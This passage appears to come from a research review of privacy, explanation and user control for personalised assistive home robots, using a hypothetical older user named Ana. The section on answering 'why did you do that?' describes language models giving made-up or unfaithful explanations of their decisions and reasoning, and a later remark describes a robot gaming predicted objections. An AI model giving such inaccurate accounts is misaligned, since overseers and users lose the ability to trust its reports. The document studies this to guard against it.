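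A falling bar might upset someone with cognitive impairment, or persuade her that she can't do something she still can. The robot should compare her results with her own earlier ones, leave out other people's averages, and ask whether she wants to see memory estimates. If she doesn't, they should still be available if she changes her mind.

### Models with no entries to read

Kay's approach assumes that the system stores separate, named items. A neural network trained on Ana's sessions may contain no item called "memory level", only numerical parameters that together make easy exercises more likely. Andriella and colleagues note that with such models, even the designers may struggle to understand how a decision was made or whether it was accurate.

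A developer can avoid much of this problem by making the network estimate a few named quantities, such as memory level and tiredness, and letting only those quantities influence behaviour. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) call this a concept bottleneck. Ana can then read the quantities, and her therapist can see how the robot would behave if one of them were different. The model may perform worse because it discards information that the named quantities don't capture. The names can also mislead, because a network may learn to encode other information in a value labelled "tiredness".

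If the network already exists, a second model can try to detect Ana's memory level from the network's internal activity. Success would show that the network contains this information, but not that the robot uses it to choose exercises.

Changing the input gives better evidence of a cause. The developer can remove the scores from the week of Ana's cold, run the same network again and see whether it still selects level two. If it now outputs level four, those scores made the difference. This test works without readable entries, but someone has to think of the right change to make. If tired movements and low scores are each enough to lower the level, removing only one will leave the level unchanged, and the developer may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

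None of these methods will work for some models. The robot should then tell the user that it can't show the reason, and the developer should not use the model for choices that matter, such as the difficulty of rehabilitation exercises, where an unexplained choice does much more harm than an unexplained choice of greeting.

### An inspection screen for Ana

Suppose Ana normally finished eight out of ten memory exercises at level four, but only three out of ten in the week she had a cold. The robot moved her to level two, where she has since finished 19 out of 20. She asks to see her memory exercises, and a screen shows the text in the middle column below. Her therapist can open the details in the right column.

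| Part | What Ana sees | Details for the therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | "Level 2 seems right for you now. You used to do level 4." | Date of the change and version of the model |
| Evidence | "You finished 3 of 10 exercises in the first week of November. You usually finished 8." | Date, score and length of each exercise |
| Confidence | "Level 2: sure. Level 4: not sure, because you haven't tried it since that week." | 19 of 20 finished at level 2; no attempts at level 4 since the change |
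| Effect | "You get shorter word lists." | Five words instead of nine; level 4 no longer offered |

The confidence line needs the most care. Ana finishes 95% of the exercises at level two, but printing "95% confident" beside the robot's choice would be misleading, because the robot hasn't tested whether level four is too hard since she was ill. The screen shows her success at level two separately from the robot's confidence that level four is too hard, so users can see the self-confirming error that the robot's own checks would miss.

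The evidence line helps because Ana or her therapist may remember the cold when they see the date, without having to understand the model. Buttons under the table would let Ana dispute the level or try a harder exercise.

### Screen or speech

Ana might prefer to ask the robot aloud. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025) asked 200 people how they would like a robot to tell them about its use of their data when nobody else was present. Most put speech first. They also preferred speech for telling the robot their decisions, followed by head gestures. But the participants were 44 years old on average and answered an online survey, so someone with memory problems may have different preferences.

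With speech, Ana doesn't have to find a menu, put on her glasses or remember which symbol opens her data. But she has to keep the answer in mind while she thinks about it, and by the third sentence she may have forgotten the first. A screen keeps the words in view and lets her show them to someone later, but it can confuse her if it has too many choices.

The robot should probably use both speech and text. It can say one sentence and show the same sentence in large letters until Ana dismisses it. It should give details only when she asks for them. To test whether this works, a developer can ask users to explain in their own words what the robot recorded and what it concluded. If asked "Did you understand?", too many users would say yes out of politeness.

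Speech can also reveal personal data to other people in the room. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Personal Data Communication Policy in Human-Robot Interactions*, Riches, Koay and Holthaus studied this with 220 people, 182 of them online and 38 in a house fitted out for robot research. In the scenario, the robot delivered three reminders while a neighbour was visiting, about a favourite television programme, a political party membership and an overdue phone bill. One version of the robot said everything aloud. The other gave the programme reminder aloud, asked whether to say the membership reminder aloud or send it to the participant's phone, and sent the bill reminder straight to the phone.

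When Riches and colleagues asked whether people would trust the robot to keep their data secure, 86% said yes for the selective version and 13% for the version that said everything. The gap is large partly because the second robot was so indiscreet. The experiment didn't include a robot that sent all three reminders to the phone, so it can't show that sorting reminders by sensitivity is better than always being discreet.

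The phone may not suit Ana either, because she could miss the message or forget to look. Her robot could wait until the neighbour leaves, or turn its screen towards Ana and say only that it has a message. It has to word any question carefully, because asking "Shall I read out your memory results?" in front of the neighbour would reveal most of what it should keep private.

### Showing recording while it happens

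A notice that Ana accepted at setup won't remind her six months later that the robot is listening, and it won't help her neighbour at all. Andriella and colleagues therefore recommend signals during use that show when a robot is recording, sending data elsewhere or drawing on stored data.

**Light** is silent and can stay on while the robot records. But the neighbour may not see it from behind the robot, and Ana may forget what blue means. A printed label beside the light can remind her. The manufacturer can also wire the light to the camera's power supply, so that no software fault or intruder can turn on the camera without the light.

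**Sound** reaches people who aren't looking at the robot. A constant tone would be irritating, so it makes more sense for the robot to play a short sound or phrase when recording starts and stops. People with hearing loss may miss it, and someone who arrives halfway through a recording won't have heard it. The robot could repeat the phrase when it detects a new person.

**Posture** needs less explanation, because most people will understand a robot that lowers its head, turns to the wall or closes a shutter over its camera. But it can create a false sense of privacy. A robot facing the wall may still have a microphone on and a depth sensor at the back, and the Snackbot interviews suggest that people wouldn't realise this. A robot that uses posture as a privacy signal should switch off every sensor that the posture appears to cover.

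Ana's robot could have a labelled light and a camera shutter, and answer "Are you recording?" whenever asked. The answer should cover all its sensors and where the data are going, for example, "The camera is off. The microphone is on, and the sound stays in this room."

Telling people more about what a robot does won't always make them more comfortable. Mannheim and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which disclosing both speech and face recognition raised privacy concerns compared with disclosing face recognition alone. If people become more worried when they learn what a robot does, the notice has probably worked, so their worry is not a good reason for a company to disclose less. It is better to test a recording signal by whether people in the room can correctly say which sensors are on than by how comfortable they feel.

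The number of people who agree is a poor measure of how well a robot informs them. Sakai and colleagues found that people gave a robot permission to use their personal information more often when it notified them, but that adding a reason didn't have the expected positive effect. The reason may still have helped people decide better, including by refusing.

### Answering "why did you do that?"

Ana will rarely look for a user model, but she may well ask a question when the robot does something odd. Standard 7001 (2021), from the engineering association IEEE, provides a usable target. It sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, for different groups of people. At level 3 for users, the system must briefly and immediately explain its most recent activity when the user asks. At level 4, it must also explain what it would do in a given situation. A tester can check level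 3 by waiting for the robot to act, asking why, and seeing whether it answers.

A useful answer gives the evidence and what the robot did because of it. If Ana asks why her reminder came so late, the robot might say, "You ignored most reminders before ten o'clock last month, so I waited." She can immediately tell whether this is reasonable. She couldn't check an answer like "I'm personalising your experience", even though it would also be brief and immediate.

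In many designs, one program chooses the exercise and a language model handles the conversation. If the language model has no access to the record of a decision, it will still answer questions about it, but it can only generate a likely reason. Suppose the program lowers Ana's exercise level because of her scores during a week when she had a cold. Ana also once complained that an exercise was tiring, so when her therapist asks why the level fell, the robot may answer that Ana prefers easier exercises. This sounds considerate and fits what the therapist knows, so she leaves the level alone and doesn't learn the real cause.

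Letting the language model make the decision doesn't solve this, because its explanation is also generated text and may not describe the computation behind the choice. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

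The reasoning that some models write before they answer can be incomplete as well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but a developer can't assume that a convincing explanation is true.

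To fix this, the program that chooses the exercise should save the inference and the evidence it used, and the language model should only put that record into plain words. If there is no record, the robot should say that it doesn't know why it acted. Developers can also test explanations by removing the stated cause and running the decision again. If the robot still lowers the level without Ana's complaint, the complaint was probably not the reason.

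A robot could therefore meet the IEEE's level 3 with a wrong explanation. The standard is a good test of whether Ana gets an answer, but checking whether that answer is true requires the saved record.

### Setting limits by room, task and person

Once Ana knows what the robot records, she may want it to record less. With many robots, she can only accept everything or do without the robot. A product manager told Mannheim and colleagues that his company had made a piece of plastic to cover the camera when he had the robot at home, but the product had no setting for turning off individual functions. He assumed that people who let a robot with a camera into their home probably care less about privacy.

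Another participant, a researcher at a private company, had a different experience with a group of older people. They first told her that none of their data should leave the robot. After discussing the advantages and disadvantages, including that a doctor might want to know about a health problem, they accepted sharing as long as they could decide which data went to whom.

Andriella and colleagues recommend controls that let people adjust sensing and personalisation to the context. Ana's might include the following:

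| Type of limit | Example | What Ana gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Room | No camera or microphone in the bathroom | The robot can't notice a fall there, so she needs a pull cord |
| Task | The robot deletes exercise video after scoring it | Her therapist can't watch how she moved |
| Person | The robot doesn't identify visitors | It can't greet them by name |
| Inference | No estimates of her mood | It won't suggest calling her daughter when she sounds sad |

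The screen where Ana makes the choice should show the last column. Limits also have drawbacks. Mannheim and colleagues describe an extreme case, a robot that neither stores personal data nor connects to the internet. It protects privacy well but can't recognise its user at the next session. A robot that stores data locally and stays offline can still personalise, which may be a better compromise for Ana.

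Limits on what a robot infers are necessary because different sensors can reveal the same thing. In *Ethically-Aware Participatory Design of a Productivity Social Robot for College Students*, Lalwani and Salam (2025) interviewed 32 students, nine of whom then designed study robots in teams at a workshop. One team left out the camera for privacy and used a smartwatch to monitor stress instead. The student wouldn't be filmed, but the robot could still track her stress. If Ana doesn't want the robot to estimate her mood, covering the camera won't be enough, because the robot can still estimate it from her voice.

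The students also wanted users to have a manual on/off switch and access to all stored information. One design saved monitoring videos to a memory card that the student could open, and deleted them after two days. A card makes it simple to tell where the data are, at least for people who can use one.

When limits apply by person, the robot might have to recognise the neighbour to avoid recording her, which means storing her face or voice. It can avoid this by recognising only Ana and treating everyone else as an unknown visitor. Ana could also say "I have company" to switch on stricter settings, but she may forget, so the robot should offer to switch them on when it hears a second voice.

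When two limits conflict, the stricter one should apply. For example, if a neighbour walks in during an exercise, the robot can stop saving video but keep counting repetitions.

Too many choices would make the controls hard to use. With four rooms, five tasks and four people, Ana would face 80 combinations for each sensor. A few ready-made settings, such as "normal", "visitors" and "private", would cover most of her day. The robot can ask about anything unusual when it comes up, preferably before other people arrive. In the survey by Nilgar and colleagues, 100 people wanted a robot to ask permission to share data both beforehand and at the time, 99 wanted it to ask only beforehand, and one wanted it to ask only at the time.

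### Experiments on information and control

In the main part of their study, Nilgar and colleagues tested whether people care more about being informed or being able to refuse. The 200 participants watched four videos of about two minutes each and imagined being the client of a human coach. A robot shown on a screen assisted the coach and had access to the client's activity tracker. It inferred from the tracker and a calendar entry for a "date night" that she might have been intimate with someone, and shared this during the session.

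The videos varied the robot's transparency, the client's control and the robot's proactivity. With high transparency, the robot told the client beforehand what it had concluded, while with low transparency it named only the types of data. With user control, it asked her before the session whether she approved all, some or none of the items. A proactive robot raised the findings without waiting for the coach to ask. After each video, participants rated how appropriately the robot had treated the client's privacy and how much they trusted it, on scales from 1 to 7.

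| Transparency | User control | Proactive | Privacy rating | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| High | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| Low | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| High | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

The videos with user control scored about 1.6 points higher for privacy on average. Of the two videos without user control, the one with the more transparent robot did not score significantly higher, even though that robot also waited for the coach to ask. Participants knew that the client had already agreed to give the robot access to her tracker, but they evidently didn't think this general consent settled what the robot should share.

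The result has two weaknesses. The researchers showed only four of the eight possible combinations, so they can't fully separate the effect of control from the combined effect of transparency and proactivity. That combined effect would have to be very large to explain the gap, but the design can't rule it out. The participants also watched an avatar disclose someone else's secrets, which is very different from living with a robot.

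In the script, the client approved every request the robot made for permission. The control therefore kept nothing from the coach, yet it still raised the privacy ratings. Being able to refuse has value even for someone who agrees, but the ratings can't show whether a control protects any data.

In *Never trust anything that can think for itself*, Stapels, Penner and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of strict privacy settings and of choosing the settings separately, in two online experiments with a total of 320 German university students. In the first, participants judged a robot with either strict or lenient privacy settings. The strict settings increased trust and willingness to disclose personal information, and reduced mixed feelings about the robot. In the second, some participants chose the settings and others judged a robot with preset ones. Choosing the settings mainly affected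 how much participants liked the robot, whether they wanted contact with it and the intimacy of the information they might share.

Choice and strictness therefore seem to have different effects, and a robot can offer both by starting with strict settings that Ana can relax. But the students were judging an imagined robot, and most were probably fifty years younger than she is.

Both experiments also point to a danger, because people who feel protected may reveal more. Mannheim and colleagues cite earlier work by Brandimarte and colleagues (2013) in which people revealed more when they felt more in control. This may be fine if the protection is real, but if a "private" button turns off the camera light and leaves the microphone on, Ana may talk more freely to a robot that is still recording her. Andriella and colleagues cite a short conference paper by Kim and colleagues (2025) for the point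 that a robot can give an impression of privacy that doesn't match what it does. A manufacturer should therefore check every privacy control against what the robot stores and sends, and not rely on how reassuring users find it.

### The privacy paradox

Some developers see little need for such controls because people say they worry about privacy but use the product anyway, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux found a version of this paradox for social robots in a 2020 survey. Respondents worried most about how manufacturers would handle their data, less about other people's access, and least about a robot entering private rooms or using their belongings. But the benefits they expected had more influence than these concerns on whether they intended to use a robot.

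The survey measured intentions, since few respondents could have had much experience with robots, and it asked about social robots in general. In a later experiment, *Do Privacy Concerns about Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* (2021), the same researchers described a fictional robot and varied how much it invaded people's privacy. This time, privacy concerns did reduce the intention to use the robot. People were more willing to use the privacy-friendly version, although both versions had the same functions.

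The two results are compatible. Someone who needs help at home may accept a robot that records too much if the alternative is no robot, and still prefer one that records less. The paradox may partly reflect the "all or nothing" choice that developers offer. Ana keeps using her robot, which shows that she finds it worth having, but she may not agree to the microphone in her bedroom. The only way to find out is to let her switch the microphone off without losing her reminders.

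## Correcting and overriding the robot's behaviour

A user who says "no" to a robot can mean several things, and each needs a different change inside the robot. Suppose Ana is having coffee with her neighbour on a Tuesday afternoon when the robot rolls up and announces an exercise, and she says "No". She may want it to stop moving, drop the exercise for today, or never offer one when she has company. She may also want it to stop assuming that she likes to exercise at three, or to stop guessing what she likes at all. If the robot has only one response to "no", it will either do the same thing next Tuesday or stop doing something she wanted it to continue.

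### Five controls

| Control | What Ana might say | What changes inside the robot | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the movement | "Stop!" | The motors halt; the task and the user model stay as they were | Until someone deliberately restarts it | A separate restart command |
| Cancel this action | "Not now" | The planner drops the task and any repeats of it | This occasion | Ask for the action again |
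| Forbid this kind of action | "No exercises when I have company" | A rule removes the action from the robot's options | Until the rule expires or someone lifts it | Lift the rule |
| Edit the user model | "I can do level four" | One entry gets a new value, which affects every behaviour that uses it | Until new evidence changes it, unless the entry is locked | Restore the earlier value |
| Return to unpersonalised behaviour | "Treat me like anyone else" | The robot stops using the user model and follows its standard settings | Until someone switches personalisation back on | Switch it back on |

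If a robot repeats unanswered reminders after ten minutes, it must not count a cancelled reminder as unanswered. The robot may also have to finish part of a cancelled task. If it is carrying a cup when Ana cancels, it should put the cup down somewhere safe before it leaves.

An automatic update can undo an edit to the user model. Suppose the therapist raises Ana's memory level from two to four, but the calculation still includes her poor scores from the week she had a cold. The next update may put the level back to two. The therapist therefore needs to be able to mark those scores as unrepresentative or lock the new value for a few weeks. The lock should not be permanent, because Ana's memory may really get worse.

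When Ana switches personalisation off, the robot should by default stop both using her user model and adding to it. If it kept learning in the background, she would switch personalisation back on to find that the model had changed without her seeing it. The robot must keep applying her prohibitions, the exceptions she agreed to and her therapist's medical limits, because the standard programme might include a movement that could injure her. A week without personalisation would let Ana find out what it does for her, which is hard to tell while it is on.

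### Stopping for safety

A safety stop has to work when the speech recognition, the internet connection or the user model has failed, so it needs its own button and circuit. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, describes three ways to stop: cut the power at once, brake and then cut the power, or brake and leave the power on. It allows only the first two for an emergency stop. A home robot's designer has to choose carefully between them, because an arm without power may drop a hot kettle or sag onto the person beside it. Releasing the button should never be enough to restart the robot.

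An override of personalisation goes through the software and depends on the robot correctly identifying what the person wants. The robot's records should also keep these overrides separate from uses of the stop button. If Ana presses the stop button because a child has run in front of the robot, she has expressed no opinion about exercise. If the robot logs the stop as a refusal, it will start offering her fewer exercises.

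*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot control system that, after each job, separately records whether the movement worked, whether the action was acceptable to the person and whether the whole task succeeded. Each entry can be true, false or unknown. The system does not judge acceptability when a movement is interrupted. In one simulated trial of 120 jobs, the robot completed the movement in 108, but only 96 of those met both the person's requirement and the goal of the job. A robot that checked only its own movements would have counted the 12 other completed movements as successes.

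People who know only the stop button will use it for everything, so when someone restarts the robot, it should ask whether to carry on with what it was doing.

### Why a prohibition has to be a rule

Suppose the robot estimates how likely Ana is to accept its ten o'clock reminder from her past answers. She has accepted 18 reminders and refused 2:

18 / 20 = 0.90

Ana now says that she doesn't want this reminder any more. If the robot treats this as one more answer, the estimate hardly moves:

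18 / 21 ≈ 0.86

The reminder comes again the next morning. If the robot speaks whenever the estimate is above 0.50, the number of further refusals *n* that Ana needs is:

18 / (20 + *n*) = 0.50, so *n* = 16

With one reminder a day, she has to refuse for more than two weeks. Each reminder she accepts in the meantime, perhaps out of politeness, adds another refusal to the total. The number she needs is the difference between past acceptances and past refusals, so it grows with the robot's experience. After 180 acceptances and 20 refusals, she would need 160 more refusals, which would take over five months.

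A developer might try to fix this by giving recent answers more weight. If each new answer makes up a fifth of the estimate, three refusals bring it down from 0.90 to 0.46, and the reminders stop. But learning systems often retry an option they rate poorly, to check whether the rating is still right. If Ana accepts one such trial reminder, the same weighting that let her refusals lower the estimate quickly raises it to 0.57, and the daily reminders return.

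The prohibition therefore has to stay outside the estimate, as a rule that later learning can't override. The robot should first remove every option that a rule forbids, then compare the rest and choose the best, so that it doesn't matter whether the estimate is 0.90 or 0.99. Declared rules work this way in Zhang and colleagues' system. They apply regardless of which learning method the robot uses, and nothing the robot learns can relax them.

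Many robots use a correction once and then discard it, so people have to repeat themselves. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) addresses this problem with ARCHITECT, a system that turns each correction given in words into a short rule or piece of code and adds it to a permanent library. A language model can consult this library when it writes new instructions for the robot, which spares people much of the repetition. But the model can consult a rule and still produce an action that breaks it, so enforcing a prohibition also requires a separate program that checks each proposed action and blocks the forbidden ones.

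Each rule should record what it forbids and in which circumstances, who set it and when, when it ends, and who may lift it. Ana gave no answers about the reminder while it was forbidden, so the robot's estimate is still 0.90. If the rule is lifted and the developer doesn't reset the estimate, the robot will resume the reminder as confidently as before she objected.

### How far a "no" should reach

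Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." She might want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. The difference matters only when the laptop moves to the middle of the table, because the old spot is then fine under the laptop rule but still wrong under the edge rule.

Their system keeps a weight for each of about 1,800 possible rules and assumes that any verdict has a 5% chance of being misleading. After a verdict, it multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted that verdict and by 0.05 if it didn't, and then rescales the weights. If the laptop rule and the edge rule start out equally likely, "Not there" leaves them at 50% each, because both predicted it. Suppose the laptop then moves, the robot uses the old spot again and the person accepts. The weight of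 the laptop rule, compared with the edge rule alone, becomes:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

The robot can therefore learn a great deal about which rule is correct from one verdict in the right situation, but nothing from any number of objections in the original one.

The system also remembers individual verdicts. If a situation is nearly identical to one it has seen, it reuses the earlier verdict. Otherwise, it combines predictions from memory, the possible rules and a third predictor, giving more weight to whichever has predicted past verdicts better. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a system that only remembered corrections, on 150 simulated sites where each system could ask up to three questions. The combined system took 14% fewer wrong actions in new situations and 27% fewer when situations recurred, and it asked fewer questions. However, the simulated person always gave a clear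 yes or no, and Ana may not.

Ana might refuse the exercise because her neighbour is there, because of the hour, or because she has just eaten cake. The robot can ask, "Just today, or whenever you have company?" If she doesn't answer, it should choose the interpretation that would do less harm if it were wrong. For example, if she objects to the robot announcing her tablet in front of a visitor, it should assume that she means all visitors, but not that she wants no tablet reminders at all, because she might then miss a dose.

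### When a rule should end

A ban can remain in force after the reason for it has gone. If Ana bans morning exercises while she has a cold, she may forget to lift the ban when she recovers and lose months of practice. When she sets a rule, the robot should ask how long she wants it to last. A fixed end date such as "until Friday" is easier to carry out than "until I'm better", which requires somebody to tell the robot that she has recovered.

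Robots are not good at noticing such changes themselves. In some of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the person's requirement changed halfway through without warning. Where situations recurred, the system kept relying on the person's verdicts from before the change and, when it could not ask questions, scored slightly worse than the simpler memory it had beaten earlier. Making it discard old approvals that a new objection contradicted closed only about 5% of the gap between it and a system that knew the new requirement.

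A robot that suspects a rule is out of date should ask about it and keep to the rule until it gets an answer. It can't ask every week, or the questions will become the nagging that Ana wanted to stop. Better times to ask are the rule's expiry date, a change in her health and the regular review of her agreement with the provider. If she doesn't reply, the ban should continue unless it blocks something she needs, such as a medicine reminder. In that case, the robot should raise the matter with the person she has appointed for that kind of question.

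An expired rule may become useful again. In a longer version of the simulation by Wang and Srivastava, the resident fell ill a second time. A simple method that kept a dated history of where it had seen each object became 59 percentage points worse at choosing the right room on the first day of the first illness, but only 31 points worse on the first day of the second. A method that kept only written notes dropped by 51 points and then by 48, so it gained almost nothing from the earlier illness. These figures are a rough guide because they come from only three households, but erasing the record of the first illness removed the simple method's advantage.

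The same approach would suit Ana's rules. If the robot archives the ban on morning exercises with its dates and reason, then the next time she has a cold it can ask, "Last time you didn't want exercises in the morning. Shall I skip them again?" She should still be able to have the archive deleted. Andriella and colleagues point out that deliberate forgetting, such as letting old entries fade, can keep a robot from acting on outdated assumptions. The robot can reasonably let its own guesses fade, but not instructions a person gave it.

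### Approval before the robot helps

The controls so far let Ana react to something the robot has already begun. Some help should need her approval first, because a robot may act without being asked. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns when to do this. Its memory divides a routine into phases, such as preparing breakfast and eating it, and pairs triggers with actions in each phase. For example, the robot brings the cereal when the user sits down with an empty bowl. At the end of each day, a model that can interpret video uses the recording and any feedback from the user to rewrite the memory for the next day.

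Over five days of a breakfast and desk routine, the delay before the system chose the right task fell from about five seconds to one. But it also proposed unneeded help more often than the cautious systems without a memory.

The daily review treats anything the user did without the robot as a missed opportunity to help. That makes sense for a busy office worker, but Ana can still fetch her own cereal and probably should keep doing so. A robot trained this way would take over the tasks she manages alone, and the faster it learned, the less time she would have to object.

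A developer could insert an approval step between the nightly update and the next morning. The robot would describe each new habit to Ana in plain words, such as "Shall I bring the cereal when you sit down?", and she could answer "yes", "no" or "only when I ask". The robot would treat silence as a no. Ana needs to approve each type of reminder in advance, because asking "May I remind you about your tablet?" already reminds her. The robot should ask every time before an action that is hard to reverse. Lee and colleagues' routine includes throwing away a used wipe, and a robot that clears a table might throw away a note that Ana needs.

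Approving proposals takes effort, and Andriella and colleagues note that it is unclear whether people stay engaged with this kind of involvement over time. Ana would probably consider no more than one proposal a day properly. If she starts saying yes to everything, the robot should save its proposals for a review with her therapist or another supporter.

### Learning from touch, speech and demonstration

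A correction can also teach the robot something about Ana. She might push its arm aside, tell it what was wrong, or show it the right way, and each method leaves different things unclear.

Correcting a robot by touch is quick but ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that someone who pulls a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The robot may mistake any of these side effects for the intended correction. Users also can't express some wishes by moving the robot, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop.

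Ngui and colleagues suggest letting the person move the object instead. The robot repeats exactly the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable, so only the moved object can explain the change. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, corrections to the arm could not teach any of their models that only the laptop mattered. After corrections that moved the laptop, one model came close to the right answer. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and plan to study whether people would naturally correct a robot this way.

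A correction in words can include the reason for it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested FLEX, a system that uses such corrections to change which features of a situation the robot takes into account. Participants saw the robot's path beside the correct one and typed what was wrong, for example that it should avoid electronics when carrying coffee. After a series of corrections, the system had learned the preference. However, the participants could see the correct path, while Ana may know only that she doesn't like what the robot is doing.

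In a demonstration, a person shows the robot the whole action, for instance by guiding its arm. This works well for movements that are hard to describe, but it takes more effort, and the robot can copy details the person didn't mean to teach it. For example, if Ana puts a plate on the lowest shelf because her shoulder is stiff, the robot may learn to use only that shelf.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

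A correction shows that a person preferred the new movement to the old one, but not that it was the best possible. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) builds on this idea and also uses the timing of each correction. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

They divide each correction into what the robot did before the person intervened, what it had planned to do next, and what the person made it do instead. From these parts, they learn a function *V* that gives each moment a score for how good the person would consider it. Two kinds of comparison train the function:

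- How people correct: at each of 30 matching points along the two paths, *V*(corrected) > *V*(planned).
- When people correct: before the intervention, *V*(moment *t*) > *V*(moment *t* + 1), on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the method treats each comparison as a probability:

P(person prefers *a* to *b*) = Θ((*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)) / σ)

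Θ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and σ sets the expected amount of inconsistency. Two moments with equal scores give a probability of 50%. Wang and Fitzgerald set σ to 0.1, so a score difference of 0.1 gives about 84%. Training adjusts *V* to make the comparisons in the data as probable as possible.

Nobody can observe what a person really values, so the researchers tested the function indirectly. The first test was to infer where the person wanted the object to go. The model that combined both kinds of comparison did best, although its lead over the better single-source models was not statistically significant. The second test was to predict how soon the person would step in. In the runs used to tune the models, the one trained on timing was off by about 0.9 seconds on average, while those trained on how people corrected were off by 1.1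 to 1.2 seconds. The combined model did about as well on people whose corrections it had never seen. Results on both tests were worse when the researchers assumed that the robot's behaviour first improves and then gets worse, although that assumption sounds more realistic.

A robot that could predict when Ana was about to object might slow down or ask her first. But it could also use the prediction to stay just within what she will tolerate, which would be a reason not to reward it simply for being corrected less. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used their scores to change a robot's behaviour, so it isn't known whether people would need to correct it less.

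The timing assumption may also fail for Ana. If she needs several seconds to work out what is wrong and reach the robot, the method will treat whatever the robot is doing when she gets there as the mistake. If she doesn't step in, it may be because she is tired or unsure, so the robot can't take her inaction as approval.

### Programming by the user

Ana could also tell the robot in advance what to do, instead of correcting it afterwards. She could do this with end-user programming tools, which let people without technical training write a robot's instructions. A common form of instruction is the trigger-action rule, which specifies an event, sometimes a condition, and a response. For example, at four o'clock, if nobody else is in the room, the robot says that it's time for the memory tablet. Such a rule is a form of customisation that Ana can read later.

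Even short rules can go wrong. In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015), Huang and Cakmak found that people confuse events, which happen at one moment, with states, which last. The rule "When my neighbour comes, be quiet" leaves out when the robot may speak again. Before Ana switches the rule on, a good rule editor would prompt her for this and show her how the robot would have behaved under the rule last week.

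People with cognitive impairments have rarely had the chance to use such tools. In *PODER* (2025), Cruz-Sandoval, Murakami and colleagues worked with seven people aged 62 to 91. Six had mild cognitive impairment and one had just been diagnosed with dementia. Only one of the seven had ever developed software. Each spent 1.5 to 2.5 hours programming a small social robot with the researchers.

Participants could first write or draw what they wanted on large paper blocks and hold these against the robot, for example by putting a paper face over its screen. They could also pose the robot by hand. The researchers then helped them turn their ideas into a program by joining coloured blocks on a computer, and the robot performed it straight away. One man who loved the film *Top Gun* had the robot praise him for a memory game and show a jet and fireworks. Another didn't realise he had been programming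 until the researchers told him, and said he would have been nervous if he had known.

The participants rated the system's usability at 68 out of 100, which is about average, and all of them said they enjoyed it. Several felt more confident afterwards. One concluded that robots only do what people tell them to, which is useful for a user to understand if she is going to overrule one.

The study shows that people like Ana can decide what a robot says and does with help, but not that they can manage its rules alone. The researchers sat beside the participants throughout, the sessions took place only once, and people who dislike technology may not have volunteered. The programming blocks cover speech, pictures, facial expressions, movement, repetition and delays, but none sets a trigger. Participants therefore programmed what the robot would do in a given scenario, but not how it would recognise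 the scenario. At least one participant wanted triggers, as he imagined a three o'clock medicine reminder that would congratulate him once he had taken his tablets.

### How much control people want

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine owning four versions of the same household robot. One acted on its own, one learned from the user's demonstrations, a paid operator controlled another remotely, and the user steered the last. Participants rated their sense of agency, meaning how far they would feel in control of what happened, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a model to the ratings:

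- A robot that the user steers starts at 3.4.
- If the robot acts on its own, the rating falls by 0.9.
- If a third party programs or operates it, the rating falls by 2.0.
- If both apply, the two effects overlap, so the rating recovers by 1.0.

The robot that the user taught gets 3.4 − 0.9 = 2.5, and the fully autonomous one, which the manufacturer programmed, gets 3.4 − 0.9 − 2.0 + 1.0 = 1.5. Who decides what the robot does seems to matter more to people than whether it acts by itself. This supports giving Ana her own rules, because she can keep the convenience of a robot that acts without waiting for her.

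The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because only the description of the robot that users taught, not the autonomous one, included the option to take over with a controller if they were unhappy with it. Some of the difference may come from this override.

People's preferences also depended on the risk. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the robots that acted on their own. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, most ranked the robot they steered themselves first, and the autonomous one came last. Some ranked the steered robot lower because they doubted they could control it well. All participants were between 18 and 34 and had only read about the robots, so the survey is weak evidence of what Ana would choose.

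Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, let people use a real robot. Their 24 participants steered an arm towards objects with a joystick while the robot steered towards the same objects, and the system blended the two commands:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the person has full control of the direction, and at α = 1 the robot does. When the researchers set α, higher values produced shorter, more efficient paths but made people feel less in control. Efficiency alone would therefore be a poor basis for choosing α, although some people at high values had nearly ideal paths and still felt reasonably in control.

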